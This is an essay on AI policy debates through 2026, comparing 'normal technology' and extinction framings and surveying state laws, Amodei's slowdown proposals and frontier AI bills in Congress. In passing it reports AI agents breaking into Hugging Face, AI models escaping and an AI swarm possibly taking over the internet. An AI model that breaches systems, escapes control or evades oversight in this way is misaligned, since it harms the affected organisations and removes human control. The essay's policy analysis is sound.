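| Build knowledge and capacity | Research on risks, technical experts in government, transparency rules for developers | Still helps |
| Prepare specific defenses | Early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and researchers | Still helps |
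| Spread AI and authority widely | Open models, competition, several regulators instead of one | Might make AI harder to control |

They want governments to pursue the last group cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course is hard with open models because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Their main precedent is cybersecurity. When worms and other internet attacks were new, a 15-year-old could bring down a leading e-commerce site. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, building safer browsers and getting better at distributing repairs, while governments didn't restrict access to computers. For years, programs have been far better than people at finding software flaws, and they have mostly helped defenders even though anyone can use them. This precedent is weaker now that AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them, as Anthropic's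 experience with Mythos Preview showed.

The danger of concentration depends largely on whether society could recover from a failure. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of making a disastrous mistake, independently of the others. The chance that at least one makes it is about 6% with three developers and 64% with fifty. If a mistake harms only that developer's customers, society may well be better off with fifty, because no single failure affects everyone. But if one mistake could kill everyone, three developers are much safer. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against concentration is therefore strong for fraud, faulty software and most cyberattacks, but weak for extinction, which they consider too speculative to justify nonproliferation.

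Narayanan and Kapoor count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. But under their plan, hospitals, schools, power companies and taxpayers would pay for much of the protection against a danger that AI companies helped create. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that restrictions on the companies are "morally satisfying" for this reason.

### Acting before there is harm

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow compared with AI. He writes that AI models could barely write a coherent line of code four years earlier, and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. At that pace, a legislature that waits for clear evidence of harm and then spends three years on a law would be regulating obsolete systems.

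The United States has often waited for a technology to cause harm before regulating it. Congress did not create federal safety standards for cars until 1966, after crashes had killed tens of thousands of people a year for decades. The delay was terrible, but the country could survive it and learn from it. The objection to the incremental framing is that it leads people to expect that they could also survive AI's harms and learn from them.

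Narayanan and Kapoor reply that acting early has drawbacks too. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post bomb-making instructions online, whatever the purpose. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

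They derive three signs from cases like these that a government is taking "extraordinary" action, which needs a stronger justification. The government restricts an activity before anyone has shown harm, puts the burden on people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The test is useful, but they designed it mainly for misuse, in which a criminal does the damage with a company's product. When OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face two months later, OpenAI was directly responsible and the harm had already happened. A law against such failures would hardly count as extraordinary by their test if Congress passed it in the usual way.

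Narayanan and Kapoor write that regulation and innovation are not opposites, and that rules can help a technology spread. They cite a 2000 law that gave electronic signatures legal force, and the 2016 drone rules, after which the number of registered drones rose rapidly. The charge that incremental framing gives cover to opponents of regulation is therefore unfair to them, although a politician can call AI "normal" without supporting the policies they propose.

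The charge about urgency is harder to dismiss. In their May essay, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, where both camps agreed. They blame a government that has become bad at ordinary policymaking, because resilience requires many agencies to cooperate for years. They are probably right, but their approach then depends on the kind of government they say America lacks. Frightened people sometimes get a slow government to act, though Narayanan and Kapoor worry that it will then decide hastily.

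### From Bletchley to Paris

The extinction framing had its first big success with governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, and leading companies agreed to let governments test new models. But the declaration was not binding, and no country began licensing developers as a result.

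California came closer to binding rules. Senate Bill 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a written safety plan, a way to fully shut down the model and a yearly outside audit. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and the attorney general could have sued them. Opponents feared the bill would hurt open models, because a developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers. But the final version required a shutdown only for copies under the developer's control.

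Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, so it might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. This objection is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But he also agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". Narayanan and Kapoor recall that some opponents were self-interested companies, while many scholars objected because the bill restricted people on the basis of premises they did not share. Extinction framing seems to have mobilized opponents of the bill as well as supporters.

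In 2025 governments turned from "safety" to "security" and competition. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. At a Paris summit that February, Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June.

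Lost credibility could explain this turn, since the 2023 warnings had caused much alarm and no catastrophe had followed. But the United States had also changed presidents, and both countries wanted investment. The turn didn't favor people who worry about present harms either. Britain's renamed institute kept its work on cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias. Any lost credibility also came back quickly, because the 2026 warnings reached far more people than those of 2023. Amodei now thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying the alignment of the weak models of 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

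Incremental framing can't have caused the turn either. The turn was well under way when Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in April 2025. Some politicians who rejected safety rules expected AI to be powerful enough to decide which country leads the world, rather than to bring gradual change. They did not want to slow down.

That expectation also explains much of the arms race. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that because AI is not normal, the West must keep control of its direction and must not slow its defenses while adversaries improve their weapons. Extinction warnings contain both the belief that superintelligence would give its owner enormous power, which is a reason to race, and the belief that it would kill its owner too, which is a reason to stop. Governments may listen only to the first. Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason for a race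 in careless *use* of AI, because a country that neglects safety mostly harms itself. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. The comparison doesn't cover the race to *develop* AI, where an escaped system could harm people anywhere.

The record on nonproliferation is also mixed. Washington did not ban open models after the 2023 warnings. A Commerce Department agency advised against restricting them in July 2024, and Trump's AI plan encouraged them a year later. The main nonproliferation policy has been export controls on chips, which began in October 2022, before ChatGPT, for mostly military reasons and have since become stricter. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the government now requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power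 to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported in November 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to that computing power entirely. If so, chip controls can delay a rival for longer than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, at least while chips are hard to make.

### What the states passed

Exactly a year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same author. New York and Illinois followed. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties.

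| Law | In force from | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

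None of the three requires a company to get permission before it releases a model, and none bans open models. They require much less than SB 1047 would have. They also spare small firms much of the burden that critics of extinction framing had predicted. In New York, for example, the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so small start-ups are exempt.

These laws look much like the third group in Narayanan and Kapoor's table, even though much of the demand for them came from fear of catastrophe. Someone who expects superintelligence soon would find them too weak. A company that publishes a poor safety plan and follows it has mostly complied, and New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is trivial to a company worth hundreds of billions. Illinois's audits would also come too late, because they begin in 2028 and the AI Futures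 Project expects AI able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

The states faced pressure from Washington not to regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Supporters of the ban argued that fifty sets of rules would be hard to follow, but without a federal law, the ban would have left many AI companies with almost no rules specific to AI.

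### The events of 2026

In 2026 a great deal happened in a short time, which makes it easy to mistake sequence for cause.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 4 | A bipartisan draft in Congress would override state AI laws for three years |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the attack on Hugging Face |
| July 28 | AI company employees ask the US government for a way to pace AI |
| September 8 | Coxon resigns |
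| September 12 | Amodei calls for slower development |
| September 18 | Subscribers sue four AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow down |
| September 29 | Trump announces a voluntary accord with AI companies |
| October 4 | Trump announces a federal task force |
| November 3 | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
| December 4 | Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI are open in Congress |

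*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the July letter as a request for tools to slow AI if that becomes necessary. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC11, 2026) gives the impression that the signers wanted an immediate slowdown, which is a stronger demand.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) noted that Amodei's essay came days after Coxon quit. Amodei himself gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, with outside evaluators confirming that they have, but not to stop training. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly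 reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), Altman quickly committed OpenAI to giving evaluators this access, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right."

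Those replies helped prompt the lawsuit. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four people who pay for chatbots accused the companies of agreeing to compete less, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't object to companies asking the government for rules either. Their lead lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements control its safety, so he accepts that the danger is real but rejects the companies' way of dealing with it.

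Friendly posts on X may not legally count as an agreement. But if the companies did make one, good intentions would be a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on members bidding against each other on price. The association argued that cheap engineering endangered the public, but the court held that this did not excuse the ban. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate such talks or at least permit them. The law therefore makes companies that want a joint slowdown depend on governments, as the employees had recognized in July.

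Trump's response combined some oversight with a continued push for growth. Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summed up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump also backed more data centers and renamed AI "Super Intelligence" (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact*, 2026). He thus adopted the vocabulary of people who fear superintelligence but not their conclusion. The White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, 2026).

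The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, has gone further by giving leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Trump's tone also softened in November, two months after he called the danger a hoax, though not consistently. Early in the month Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", but on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

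The midterms are poor evidence that extinction warnings move voters. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* describes candidates of both parties campaigning on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, which are all present or near-term harms. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that pro-safety campaign groups did well and that strong legislation had become much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it.

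Congress was already working on AI before September. A safety group complained that the June draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Eleven AI bills had passed committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Two days before Amodei's essay, senators of both parties were preparing a safety bill (Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). They could not have negotiated it from scratch in the two days since Coxon's resignation.

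By December, however, the proposals had changed, and none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The warnings, the election and that summer's escapes of AI models may all have contributed. The escapes prompted both the warnings and some of the work in Congress, so legislators would have had plenty of reason to act even without Coxon.

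### Who gets to write the rules

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere but that his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. The company wants the government to require its rivals to adopt tests and audits that it already carries out. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could use its existing powers much more aggressively.

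Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the law puts them there and the government can punish the bank. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth as much as the employees at the next desk, they will eventually apply for those employees' jobs. If AI companies or their investors match the salaries, the evaluators will depend on the industry for their income. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain its client Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

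METR openly disagreed with part of Anthropic's risk report, which suggests that evaluators can be useful without full independence. But Anthropic decided what outsiders could read, and METR could not stop a release under the arrangement. The task force's auditors may be in an even weaker position if the companies choose and pay them.

The best evidence about regulatory capture comes from a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to legislators and Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act. He thought the draft might even make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. This is almost the reverse of the usual accusation, that AI companies exaggerate the danger to get heavy rules that smaller rivals can't afford. A weak federal law could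 serve a large company better, because Congress may be slow to pass a second one.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for legislation to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development more generally. He still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might continue development. He also welcomed a hotline on which the United States and China will report AI incidents to each other, while asking Washington to keep its export controls. The new principles are hard to reconcile with Hashim's description of the October draft. Legislators can resolve the discrepancy by reading whatever text the company supports.

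### Where the two framings agree and divide

All three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much control they give the government.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
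| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Needs approval beforehand | Models must meet federal standards, and the government can block them |
| Limits on capability growth | No | No | The regulator may require them |

Only the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, has a formal Republican backer, Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the bill's outline on November 19. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. The government could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Amodei is right that an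 AI swarm might be able to take over the internet by September 2027, much of this bill, the strongest in Congress, would take effect too late.

People in both camps can support incident reports, independent audits and whistleblower protection. If AI is a normal technology, these measures help regulators find products that fail. If extinction is a real possibility, they may reveal a dangerous system before it escapes. They cost little compared with a ban, and a government would not regret them if the danger turned out to be small. They also attract groups that disagree about much else. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), joined consumer groups such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits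 and no weakening of state laws. The letter mentions both "plausibly existential risks" and products that endanger users.

Support for resilience is broad too. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience should be a core part of a competitive national AI strategy, and he allows for systems much more advanced than today's. The LessWrong post that rejects the idea of AI as normal technology says Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right anyway. Despite this agreement among writers, governments have been slow to pay for defenses.

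The two camps disagree about whether AI models should need official approval before release. People who fear extinction want an official to be able to refuse permission, because nobody can undo the worst mistake. Those who expect AI to be a normal technology worry that the official could delay useful products, favor established companies and stop open models. Hashim thinks the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If so, one of the policies that critics of the extinction framing feared most is already in place at the president's discretion, with no law to define or limit it. Narayanan and Kapoor's own test gives them a reason to prefer a statute to that arrangement, even if they would rather have neither.

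Limits on capability growth are harder still, because a regulator has to measure what it limits, and METR is already running short of tests difficult enough for the best models. A regulator could limit computing power instead, but Google DeepMind estimates that better algorithms make the same hardware about three times as effective each year. Freezing each developer's computing power would therefore slow progress considerably without stopping it, though it might also slow the search for better algorithms, which requires computing power.

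The camps are closer on recursive self-improvement than on growth in general. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which Hashim thinks amounts to a power to ban fully automated AI research. Amodei wants a speed limit for the same purpose, and Narayanan has said that a loop with no humans in it is arguably a better target for regulation than computing power. A rule that people must direct and check AI research would not restrict most products and open models. Inspectors would have to decide whether an engineer who approves hundreds of AI-written changes a day is actually directing the research, and they could do that only from inside the company.
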